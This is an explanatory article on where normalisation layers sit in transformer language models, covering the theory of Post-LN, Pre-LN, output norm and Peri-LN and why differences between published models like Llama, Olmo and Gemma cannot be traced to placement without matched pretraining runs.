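# Measuring the effect of normalisation placement in language models: matched small-scale pretraining and the limits of comparing published models

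## What is normalisation placement, and why might it change a model?

Normalisation placement is the position of the normalisation layers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. A normalisation layer rescales a vector of numbers to a standard size. Every well-known model family has these layers, but their placement varies between families. Meta's Llama models normalise the input to each component of the network. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise each component's output. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both.

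Moving a normalisation layer takes a line or two of code and barely changes the parameter count. But it changes how large the numbers inside the network grow and how easily training goes wrong, and it may change how good the finished model is. To test whether it affects quality, researchers pretrain pairs of models from scratch that differ only in normalisation placement.

### The block, the residual stream and RMSNorm

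A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing two sublayers. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, $d$ is 4,096 and the stack has 32 blocks.

The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, compares each query with the keys, and returns a weighted average of the values. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a survey of transformer variants, write it as

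$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns the comparison scores (the logits) into positive weights that sum to one. The feed-forward sublayer works on each token separately: a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function, another matrix multiplication.

Neither sublayer overwrites the token's vector. Each one adds its output to it:

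$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$$

Here $l$ counts sublayers, so a 32-block model has 64 of them. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Training adjusts each parameter by following a gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with that parameter. The plain addition also helps training, because gradients pass backwards through it without shrinking.

Nothing in this equation keeps $x$ at a sensible size, so models use normalisation to do that. The original transformer used LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift. Most current models use the simpler RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it.

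$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

The gain $\gamma$ holds one learned number per channel and normally starts at 1. With the gain at 1, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by its RMS of 3.54 to give (0.85, 1.13), and (300, 400) gives the same result. RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction but discards its length, and most of the theory below follows from this. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no notable difference in performance after swapping LayerNorm for RMSNorm in a 400-million-parameter model, so "LN" in the names below covers either.

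### Four placements

**Post-LN** normalises after the addition, so the norm acts on the whole stream:

$$x_{l+1}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(x_l+F_l(x_l)\big)$$

The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, both use this design (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*).

**Pre-LN** normalises the sublayer's input and leaves the stream itself alone:

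$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big)$$

Llama 3 uses Pre-LN. In Pre-LN models, the residual stream is still unnormalised after the last layer, so they apply one extra norm just before the prediction. The gradient theory depends on this final norm.

**Output norm** normalises only what the sublayer produces, before the addition:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\mathrm{Norm}\big(F_l(x_l)\big)$$

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, adopted this placement for Olmo 2 after two earlier Olmo versions with Pre-LN. In the second of the report's equations for it, the feed-forward sublayer takes the block's original input instead of the vector that attention has just updated. This looks like a slip, since the released model runs the two sublayers in sequence. The architecture in *Olmo 3* (2025) largely follows Olmo 2, and *ArchSpace* (2026) lists the same reordered RMSNorm in its Olmo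 3 configuration.

**Peri-LN** normalises on both sides of the sublayer:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\mathrm{Norm}\Big(F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big)\Big)$$

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use Peri-LN. Kim and colleagues coined the name from the Greek "peri", meaning "around", and their full recipe also normalises the embeddings that enter the first block.

QK norm is a separate choice, because it sits inside attention. It normalises the queries and keys before comparing them:

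$$\hat q=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(q),\qquad \hat k=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k),\qquad \text{logit}=\frac{\hat q\cdot\hat k}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

*IMU-1* (2026) explains that queries and keys are normalised because they can otherwise lengthen without limit during training. Their products then become so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, distinguish two versions. The headwise version, used in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, normalises each attention head's queries and keys separately (a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side). The layerwise version, used in Olmo 2 and 3, normalises the whole query vector once, before splitting it among the heads. With a gain of 1, the headwise version caps every logit at $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is about 11 for heads of length 128. The layerwise cap is higher by a factor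 of the number of heads, because one head may hold most of the vector's length.

QK norm can be combined with any normalisation placement. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, finds that in library code Qwen 3 is essentially Llama plus QK norm, with two lines added and two changed. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) points out that Gemma 2 uses Peri-LN without QK norm.

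Output norm is the placement that seems to need QK norm. If the residual stream grows tenfold, the input norm in Pre-LN cancels the growth. Under output norm, the queries and keys both grow tenfold, so the attention logits grow a hundredfold and softmax saturates. The norm on the sublayer's output is applied after softmax and can't undo this. Bertsch and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with output norm and no QK norm, and the runs consistently diverged (the error rose sharply and did not recover) before 140 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues accordingly regard QK norm as a substitute for an input norm in attention. Olmo 2's feed-forward sublayer has no such substitute.

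### Three things called "post-norm"

Papers name norm placements inconsistently, and "post-norm" is the most confusing term. In 2019 Nguyen and Salazar, in *Transformers without Tears*, used "PostNorm" for Post-LN, which puts the norm on the sum. Other authors use "post" for a norm on the sublayer's output before the sum. Bertsch and colleagues use the clearer term "post-sublayer-norm" for this, but *Methods of improving LLM training stability* describes Gemma 2 as having "pre and post normalization", where "post" means Peri-LN's norm on the sublayer's output. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) use "Post-Norm" in their theory for a norm that follows the activation function (the nonlinear step) in a plain feed-forward network with no residual stream. Their background section uses the same word for Post-LN.

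The term "Peri-LN" is also used loosely. Kim and colleagues call the Olmo 2 design "OLMo2-style Peri-LN", although an Olmo 2 block has no norm on the input of either sublayer.

The normalisation placement can always be identified from the equation, whatever the paper calls it. If the $x_l$ added to $F$ is inside a norm, the design is Post-LN. The other three placements leave that $x_l$ outside every norm and differ in whether they normalise the input to $F$, its output, or both. In code, Post-LN can be identified by having the sublayer return zeros, because it still rescales the stream while the other three placements leave it unchanged.

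| Placement | Other names in use | $x_l$ outside every norm? | Norm on sublayer's input? | Norm on sublayer's output alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | post-norm, PostNorm | no | no (the previous norm has already acted on it) | no |
| Pre-LN | pre-norm, PreNorm | yes | yes | no |
| Output norm | reordered norm, post-sublayer-norm, post-norm, OLMo2-style Peri-LN | yes | no | yes |
| Peri-LN | sandwich norm, pre and post normalisation | yes | yes | yes |

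### From Post-LN to the alternatives

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017 with Post-LN. Baevski and Auli were among the first to move the normalisation to the sublayer's input, in 2018, and others soon did the same so that deeper models would train.

Nguyen and Salazar then compared the two on translation. On five small corpora, with between 10,000 and 214,000 sentence pairs, Pre-LN was level or slightly ahead, by 0.27 BLEU on average (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference). On the far larger WMT'14 English–German corpus, Post-LN scored higher, at 27.58 to 26.83. This suggests that Post-LN does better once there is enough data, but the language pair and the model configuration changed too. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about calling any placement universally best.

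Pre-LN became the default for large language models, largely because it trains reliably. Output norm and Peri-LN began appearing in prominent open-weight models in 2024. Walsh and colleagues credit the idea of output norm to a 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, who wanted to stabilise training.

### Forward growth

There are two theoretical reasons to expect normalisation placement to matter. The simpler one is that placement affects the size of the residual stream as it passes through the layers.

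If a Pre-LN model's stream starts with a variance of 1 and each sublayer adds an independent output with a variance of 1, the variances add. After 64 sublayers, the stream's variance is 65 and its typical size is $\sqrt{65}$, about 8. The next sublayer's output is about an eighth of that size, whereas the first sublayer's output was as large as the stream it was added to. Since the next norm discards the stream's length and keeps its direction, late sublayers in such a model have much less effect on the result than early ones.

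Post-LN resets the scale of the residual stream after every sublayer. The stream arrives with variance 1, the sublayer raises it to 2, and the norm brings it back to 1. Every sublayer therefore has the same relative influence when its output is added, but each reset also multiplies everything already in the stream by $1/\sqrt{2}$. After 64 resets, the original embedding's contribution along the direct path is $2^{-32}$ of its initial strength. Nguyen and Salazar made the general version of this argument. If each layer multiplies the residual path by some factor $\lambda$, the factors compound over depth, and gradients along the path explode or vanish. They conjectured that norms on the path act like a $\lambda$ different from 1.

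Xiong and colleagues proved a version of the forward calculation for randomly initialised networks. Counting blocks instead of sublayers, the expected squared length of a Pre-LN stream after $l$ blocks lies between

$$\left(1+\tfrac{l}{2}\right)d\quad\text{and}\quad\left(1+\tfrac{3l}{2}\right)d$$

Each feed-forward sublayer adds $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ to the expected squared length, because its ReLU activation zeroes the negative half of its inputs and so halves their expected squared length. Attention adds between 0 and $d$, depending on how far averaging over tokens cancels the values out. After 32 blocks the variance is therefore between 17 and 49, which is below the toy figure of 65 but also grows linearly with depth. In Post-LN, by contrast, the squared length just before each block's last norm is $\tfrac{3}{2}d$ at every depth.

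The toy calculation assumes that each sublayer's contribution has size 1. RMSNorm enforces this in output norm and Peri-LN, up to the learned gain, but in Pre-LN it is only an assumption about the weights, and training can break it. If every Pre-LN sublayer learned to write an output half as large as the current stream, to maintain its relative influence, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.25 per sublayer and exceed a million after 64 sublayers. Kim and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model through its first 6.3 billion training tokens and saw the growth change from linear at initialisation to exponential.

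Averages over the whole vector also don't show which channels account for its size. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few channels of the residual stream at a few tokens. They persist from layer to layer and hardly vary with the input, so they act like a constant added to the residual stream.

Massive activations tend to occur alongside attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and it goes to the sink.

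### Gradients at the start of training

The other reason concerns the way back down. Xiong and colleagues calculated the gradient for the second feed-forward matrix of the last block, $W^{2,L}$, in a network of $L$ blocks that has not yet trained. With high probability the gradient's size obeys

$$\text{Post-LN:}\quad \left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W^{2,L}}\right\|_F\le O\!\left(d\sqrt{\ln d}\right)$$

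$$\text{Pre-LN:}\quad \left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W^{2,L}}\right\|_F\le O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right)$$

The factor of $\sqrt{L}$ comes from the stream's growth in the forward pass. A norm divides by the length of its input, so a small change to a long vector barely changes the output, and the norm's derivative has a size of order $\sqrt d/\|x\|$. In Pre-LN, the stream that reaches the final norm has a length of order $\sqrt{Ld}$, so the gradient shrinks by $\sqrt L$ as it passes back through. In Post-LN, the last norm's input has the same length however deep the network is, so the gradient does not shrink in this way. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of almost 6 for 32 blocks.

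These upper bounds alone do not show that the Post-LN gradient is large, so Xiong and colleagues measured it. In translation models with 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, the Post-LN gradient stayed around 1.6 at every depth, while the Pre-LN gradient fell as layers were added. Post-LN gradients were also larger near the output than near the input, whereas Pre-LN gradients were about the same in every layer.

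Post-LN's need for learning-rate warm-up follows, on this account. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and warm-up raises it gradually from near zero:

$$\mathrm{lr}(t)=\frac{t}{T_{\text{warmup}}}\,\mathrm{lr}_{\max},\qquad t\le T_{\text{warmup}}$$

If the top layers start with large gradients, a full-sized first step changes their weights too much. Small steps give the gradients time to shrink, and Xiong and colleagues found that the gradients were very small after warm-up.

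In practice, Post-LN depended heavily on learning-rate warm-up. On a German–English corpus of about 153,000 sentence pairs, it scored around 34 BLEU with 4,000 warm-up steps and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at double that rate. Pre-LN reached about 34 with no warm-up.

Post-LN is clearly sensitive early in training, but it is much less clear that gradient size is the cause. Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a large gradient should not by itself produce a large step. Gradient size better explains why plain gradient descent without warm-up also failed. Initialisation also matters a great deal. Nguyen and Salazar had a Post-LN model that failed to train with 8,000 warm-up steps, and they got it to train by shrinking the initial attention weights to 0.63 of their usual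 scale. *GradInit* (2021) trained the original Post-LN design without any warm-up by changing only the initialisation.

Lin and colleagues report a more direct objection in their survey. Post-LN still failed to train stably after researchers fixed the vanishing gradients, so unbalanced gradients are not the direct cause of the instability. The instability may instead come from the forward pass, where each Post-LN sublayer supplies half the variance of the residual stream at every depth. A small change to a sublayer's weights therefore changes the model's output a lot, and these changes compound across 64 sublayers.

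### Theory beyond the first step

Xiong's proofs simplify the problem by assuming a single attention head, attention spread evenly over all tokens, and random Gaussian inputs. The larger limitation is that they describe a network only at initialisation, whereas a model may then train on trillions of tokens. Placement could matter for reasons unrelated to initialisation, or could stop mattering after early training.

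Newer theory by Francazi and colleagues also concerns initialisation, but studies what an untrained classifier predicts. In deep ReLU networks, random weights often assign nearly all inputs to a single class instead of spreading predictions evenly. LayerNorm before the activation function lets this bias grow with depth, while LayerNorm after it keeps predictions balanced. The same holds for RMSNorm, which the paper shows to be equivalent at initialisation. An early bias can persist into training and distort comparisons based on the first part of a run. However, these results apply only loosely to language models. The theorems cover networks without attention or a residual stream, and they vary the position of normalisation relative to the activation function, so they do not rank the four placements above.

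Kim and colleagues look at what happens once activations have become large. Let $h$ be the hidden vector inside the last feed-forward sublayer and $a$ that sublayer's output. In their analysis the Pre-LN gradient for the last weight matrix grows in proportion to $\|h\|$, so a massive activation means a massive gradient. Under Peri-LN the gradient is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\|h\|}{\|a\|}$$

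and since $a$ grows along with $h$, the ratio stays in check. The corresponding Post-LN bound has $\|x+a\|$ in the denominator, so a large stream $x$ can squash the gradient towards zero. The mechanism is plausible, but the Pre-LN half of the proof feeds the stream directly into the softmax that makes the prediction. Real Pre-LN models have a final norm in between, the very norm from which Xiong and colleagues derived their factor of $\sqrt L$, and it would damp some of the explosion. The paper's training runs are better evidence than its proposition.

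Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, analyse the trained model. They treat the layers as steps in time and each sublayer's output as a velocity, so training becomes an optimal control problem of finding the velocities that carry the inputs to the right final states. In Pre-LN the objective doesn't limit the velocities, and they prove that the optimal solution can be arbitrarily large. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, restores a bound, but that bound can still grow exponentially with the number of blocks $D$. For Peri-LN they prove that the average magnitude of the final stream grows at most in proportion to $D$, and its variance at most in proportion to $D^2$. The variance bound is quadratic because it allows for the worst case, in which all the sublayer outputs point in the same direction instead of being independent.

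That proof uses only the norm on the sublayer's output, so the forward bound should also hold for output norm. Kan and colleagues mislabel Olmo 2 as Peri-LN, but the error doesn't affect this bound. However, the bound depends on the largest learned gain $\gamma$, which can increase during training.

A small test with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was consistent with this. Pre-LN diverged once in five runs with weight decay and three times without it, while Peri-LN never diverged. But the exponential figure is an upper bound, and the paper's own 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, trained with tuned weight decay, stayed below it. The paper's theorem about unbounded solutions describes what an ideal optimiser could reach. Adam may never get near such a solution when trained on a finite number of tokens with a decaying learning rate.

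## Why can a difference between published models not be traced to one design choice?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, already exist with Pre-LN, output norm and Peri-LN. Comparing them to look for an effect of placement takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pretrain new ones, but the best-known families differ in much more than norm placement.

| Model | Placement | QK norm | Activation function | Context length, main pretraining stage | Training tokens | Data disclosed? | Tokeniser vocabulary |
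|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Pre-LN | no | SwiGLU | 8,192 | about 15 trillion | no | about 128,000 |
| Qwen 3 | Pre-LN | yes | SwiGLU | 4,096 | about 36 trillion | no | about 152,000 |
| Olmo 3 | output norm | yes | SwiGLU | 8,192 | about 6 trillion | yes | about 100,000 |
| Gemma 3 | Peri-LN | yes | GeGLU | 32,768 | about 14 trillion | no | about 262,000 |
| Gemma 4 | Peri-LN | yes | GeGLU | not stated | not stated | no | about 262,000 |

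The token counts are the developers' own figures, rounded. The Olmo 3 count is for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the Gemma 3 count is for the 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data only as web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025, and its pretraining section gives no token count or context length. The architecture entries for Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 match the versions that outside researchers rebuilt for *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) and *ArchSpace*.

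The models also differ in ways the table does not show. Three of every four attention layers in Olmo 3 attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and most layers in Gemma 4 have a similar limit. Gemma models scale their embeddings and parametrise the RMSNorm gain differently from Llama, according to *The novelty exposed*. Qwen 3's code is nearly the same as Llama's, but their training sets differ in size by about 21 trillion tokens.

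### More differences than models

A confound is a second difference between two models that could have caused the effect attributed to the first. In the table, every model with Peri-LN also has GeGLU and a 262,000-entry vocabulary. The only model with output norm is also the only one with open data, and it has the smallest known token count. When two differences always occur together, which statisticians call collinearity, even careful measurement of the models cannot separate their effects.

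Suppose a model's benchmark score is a baseline plus a fixed contribution from each design choice:

$$S_i=b+\sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_j$ is that feature's effect. If output norm and the Olmo data mix always appear together, then adding any number $t$ to one effect and subtracting it from the other doesn't change any predicted score.

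This toy example uses four models built like Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Gemma, with invented scores of 60, 62, 61 and 65. The two sets of effects below both start from a baseline of 60.

| Feature | Effect in account A | Effect in account B |
|---|---|---|
| QK norm | +2 | +2 |
| Output norm | +3 | −3 |
| Olmo's data | −4 | +2 |
| Peri-LN | +4 | −2 |
| GeGLU | −1 | +5 |

In account A, the Olmo-like model scores 60 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 61, and in account B it scores 60 + 2 − 3 + 2 = 61. The Gemma-like model scores 65 in both. Both accounts fit all four scores exactly, but the two newer placements raise the score in A and lower it in B.

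Training one Pre-LN model with QK norm on Olmo's data would distinguish the two accounts, because this new combination should score 58 under account A and 64 under account B. Twenty more Olmo-like models could not separate the two effects, because they would only give a more precise estimate of their sum, which is −1 in both accounts.

Differences between real models are even harder to trace, because the effects of design choices need not add. The 7-billion-parameter runs of Bertsch and colleagues diverged when they used output norm without QK norm, so the effect of output norm depends on whether QK norm is also used.

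### How the other differences could imitate placement

Data is the most serious confound. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained Llama models and Mamba models (a design that replaces attention with a different mechanism) from scratch at about 420 million parameters. They varied the data, tokeniser, model size, context length and optimiser settings, and added some published models. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. The two losses follow a curve:

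$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{val}}-E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}}$$

The $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved models onto a clearly different curve, but replacing Llama with Mamba had almost no effect.

Two Llama models from the same study show how much the choice of training data can matter. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value, and the other on C4, a more general web crawl. After about 8 billion tokens, both had an average loss of 3.58 over five collections of general text. On the test questions, the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78, with most of the gap coming from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Swapping Llama for Mamba on the same data changed the average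 test loss by at most 0.16 at this size.

So if Olmo 3 and Llama 3 score differently, data alone could be the reason, and nobody outside Meta can check, because Meta hasn't published Llama's data. Placement may still matter, because the curves describe how loss on general text converts into loss on test questions, not how quickly a given architecture reduces loss on general text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also didn't deliberately vary placement. Their own comparison had a confound too, as some downloaded models fell off the expected curve. They suspect weight tying, which shares one matrix between the input embeddings and the output layer, but did not test this.

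Differences in the amount of training data can also confound the comparison. Kim and colleagues saw the residual stream of a Pre-LN model switch to exponential growth within its first 6.3 billion training tokens. A model may therefore have larger activations because it trained on more tokens, and Llama 3 trained on about 9 trillion more than Olmo 3.

The activation function has a more mechanical route. SwiGLU and GeGLU are gated, meaning that the feed-forward sublayer multiplies two projections of its input together. For SwiGLU, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes

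$$f=W_{\text{down}}(g\odot u),\qquad g=\mathrm{silu}(W_{\text{gate}}x),\qquad u=W_{\text{up}}x$$

If training doubles both $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, the output roughly quadruples wherever the gate is large and positive. In an ungated ReLU sublayer, doubling the first matrix only doubles the output. Pre-LN adds this larger output directly to the residual stream, whereas output norm and Peri-LN normalise it first, which removes the extra length. Someone comparing an old, ungated Post-LN model with a modern, gated Pre-LN model could easily attribute spikes to the placement when the gate caused them.

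SwiGLU and GeGLU differ from each other much less. Both pass large positive inputs through almost unchanged, and at an input of −1, SwiGLU's gate gives −0.27 and GeGLU's gives −0.16. This difference probably has little effect, but the models in the table that use GeGLU are exactly those that use Peri-LN, so comparing them can't rule out a larger one.

Context length could affect attention sinks. Suppose an attention head has nothing useful to attend to and puts 90% of its weight on the first token, while the other $n-1$ tokens all have logits of 0. The sink's logit then has to be

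$$s=\ln\big(9(n-1)\big)$$

The gap needed between the sink and everything else grows with the length of the training sequence, from about 10.5 for 4,096 tokens to 12.6 for 32,768. The model may learn longer queries and keys to produce the bigger gap. Gemma 3 could have different sinks from Qwen 3 for this reason alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that context length had no effect on their curves, but they tried only 1,024 to 3,076 tokens and measured loss, so their result is little evidence about sinks.

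Other normalisation choices are the easiest to mistake for placement, because they involve the same kind of layer. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 scored above the reference on the paper's measure of effective depth when tokens were pooled in the default way. The researchers replaced the norms on the sublayer outputs with functions that do nothing, and concluded that these norms were not the source of the anomaly, even though Llama and Qwen don't have them. Removing QK norm made the anomaly much larger at all three sizes tested, so QK norm seems to have been suppressing it.

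This test is also limited, because the model learned its weights with every norm in place. Removing a norm afterwards damages a finished model and doesn't show what training without that norm would have produced. The test still shows that a guess based on the most visible difference can be badly wrong.

How much each of these routes matters in practice, for massive activations in particular, is something only controlled runs can measure.

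### The same code can measure different things

Even if two models differed only in normalisation placement, a comparison of their internals could still be misleading, because code written for one placement may compute a different quantity when applied to another.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, encountered this problem while studying how models refuse harmful requests. The method splits the residual stream into contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward sublayer, and measures how far each one pushes along a "refusal direction". The sum of these contributions should equal the total push measured in the real model, so the ratio of the two should be 1. It was about 1.0 for Llama and Qwen but 3.05 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

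The code had added up the raw outputs of the heads. That is correct for Pre-LN, where the raw output goes straight into the stream. Under output norm, the attention sublayer instead adds

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_h W_O^h z_h\Big)$$

where $W_O^h z_h$ is the output of head $h$. Imagine two heads that output (6, 0) and (0, 8). Their sum is (6, 8), with an RMS of 7.07, and with a gain of 1 the norm turns it into (0.85, 1.13). The first head therefore contributes 0.85 to the stream, and code that skips the norm reports 6.

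The repair is exact, because for one token the norm only multiplies each channel by a fixed number:

$$g=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $x$ is the sublayer's whole raw output, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every head's output by $g$ reduced the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. It also raised the feed-forward sublayers' share of the total from 0.23 to 0.384, so the error had distorted the relative importance of the parts as well as their size. The error passed the original check because that check only required a ratio of at least 0.90. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

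Without the repair to the analysis code, a comparison of Olmo with Llama would have shown Olmo's components writing about three times too strongly. Normalisation placement would have been the obvious explanation and, in a sense, the right one, but the effect existed only in the code.

The same layer name can also refer to different norms in different models. In Llama and Qwen, the module called `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the input to the feed-forward sublayer. In Gemma 2, it normalises attention's output, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* warns. A script that records this module by name in both models will run without errors but compare two different quantities. Some interventions are still safe, such as setting a sublayer's output to zero. This removes the sublayer's contribution under any of the three modern placements, since RMSNorm turns a vector of zeros into zeros.

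A third mismatch is that the models' activations differ. To decide whether a direction is special, researchers often compare it with random directions drawn to match the model's own activations. In Reblitz-Richardson's panel, the top channel accounted for 59% of the variance of the residual stream in Qwen 2.5 7B, 32% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4% in Olmo 3 7B. In Qwen, nearly every random direction lined up with that channel, so no direction could stand out against them. The same test can therefore be meaningful for Olmo but almost meaningless for Qwen. Rescaling every channel to the same variance helped, though in some cases two reasonable corrections gave opposite results.

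### A guess about Gemma's norms

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) asked whether it matters that steering changes the stream's length as well as its direction. They first measured how much that length varies, using its standard deviation divided by its mean. The length was fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more across most layers of Gemma models. They hypothesise that this is "largely due to Gemma's postnorm architecture".

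The paper fairly labels as a hypothesis its explanation that postnorm makes Gemma 2 9B differ from the other models, but the evidence is thin. Gemma 2 9B is the only Gemma among the seven models compared, alongside four Llamas and two Qwens. Anything peculiar to it could therefore explain the difference, including its GeGLU activation, scaled embeddings and training data. "Postnorm" also describes only half of the design, since Gemma 2 uses Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer.

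Simple theory doesn't obviously predict the result either. If the gains are equal in every channel, normalising a sublayer's output makes its contribution the same length for every token, which would seem to make the residual stream's length less variable. Unequal gains, or differences in how closely the contributions point in the same direction, could undo this. Placement may still be the cause, but the mechanism would need to be explained.

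The paper's main findings don't depend on this guess. Aparin and Gaintseva steered the same models with and without a change of length, at the same angle, and found that a modest increase in length could cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 under strong steering. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Each comparison changes only the length within one model, so the data, tokeniser and architecture stay constant.

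### Mix-LN, before and after the controls

Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, made a confounded comparison, acknowledged that it was confounded, and then ran a controlled one. They wanted to explain why many large language models lose so little performance when their deeper layers are deleted. They suspected Pre-LN, because its growing residual stream weakens the later layers.

They began with Llama 2 7B as the Pre-LN model and BERT-large as the Post-LN model. One of their measures was the angle between a token's vector at layer $\ell$ and its vector $n$ layers later:

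$$d(x^{\ell},x^{\ell+n})=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{x^{\ell}\cdot x^{\ell+n}}{\|x^{\ell}\|\,\|x^{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

A small value means the layers in between barely changed the vector's direction. The other measure was the change in a test score after deleting one layer. In Llama 2, layers 20 to 30 were extremely similar to their neighbours, and deleting a deep layer barely reduced accuracy on MMLU. BERT had the opposite pattern, with early layers more dispensable than deep ones. Deleting layer 2 or 3 even improved its score slightly.

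The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit many others. Li and colleagues point out that the two models differ in training data, activation function and context length. Beyond the differences they list, BERT learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, whereas Llama learned to predict the next word from the text before it. Llama 2 7B is also about twenty times larger.

The models were also scored on different tests, Llama on MMLU and BERT on SQuAD, which asks a model to mark the answer to a question within a passage. A BERT model fine-tuned for SQuAD predicts the answer from the final layer's output, so deleting a layer just below that one might hurt the model wherever the normalisation is placed.

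For the second half, they trained two 130-million-parameter Llama-style models on C4, one with Pre-LN and one with Post-LN. Both had 12 layers, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, and were trained on 2.2 billion tokens in sequences of 256. The same pattern appeared. In the Post-LN model, deleting any one of the first eight layers did little harm, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the Pre-LN model, most layers after the first were dispensable. Consistent with this, the gradients at the start of training were larger in the deeper layers under Post-LN and in the earlier layers under Pre-LN.

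The two models in the matched pair share their attention direction, training objective, data, activation function and context length, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The two placements reached almost the same perplexity, 26.78 for Pre-LN and 26.95 for Post-LN, but distributed the work over their layers in opposite ways. Placement can evidently change a model's internals a lot without changing its overall quality much, which the published models couldn't show.

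The small pair shows that placement can produce ineffective deep layers at 130 million parameters, and Llama 2 shows that a large Pre-LN model has the same pattern. It is unknown how much of the pattern in Llama 2 comes from placement and how much from size or data. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that Pre-LN is "the root cause" of the pattern in large language models.

Mix-LN is a hybrid that uses Post-LN in the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN in the rest. All models of a given size had the same settings apart from normalisation.

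| Model size | Post-LN perplexity | Pre-LN perplexity | Mix-LN perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 35.18 | 34.77 | 33.12 |
| 130 million | 26.95 | 26.78 | 26.07 |
| 250 million | 1409.09 (diverged) | 21.92 | 21.39 |
| 1 billion | 1411.54 (diverged) | 18.65 | 18.18 |

Mix-LN did best at every size, though its margin shrank at first, from 1.65 to 0.71, 0.53 and 0.47. Unlike Pre-LN, it also had the advantage of a tuned setting, since its share of Post-LN layers was the best of several values tried. A 7-billion-parameter run also looked promising, but it stopped after 13,000 steps, and Post-LN had to be limited to 2 of its 32 layers to keep training stable.

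Results for the same model also differ between the paper's tables. The 250-million-parameter Pre-LN model has a perplexity of 21.92 in one table and 23.39 in another, presumably because some setting changed. That difference is nearly three times as large as Mix-LN's gain over Pre-LN in the first table. In the second table, Mix-LN reached 22.33 and Peri-LN 23.26, so Mix-LN still did better than Pre-LN. But comparing Pre-LN from the first table with Mix-LN from the second would misleadingly favour Pre-LN, even though both models came from the same lab.

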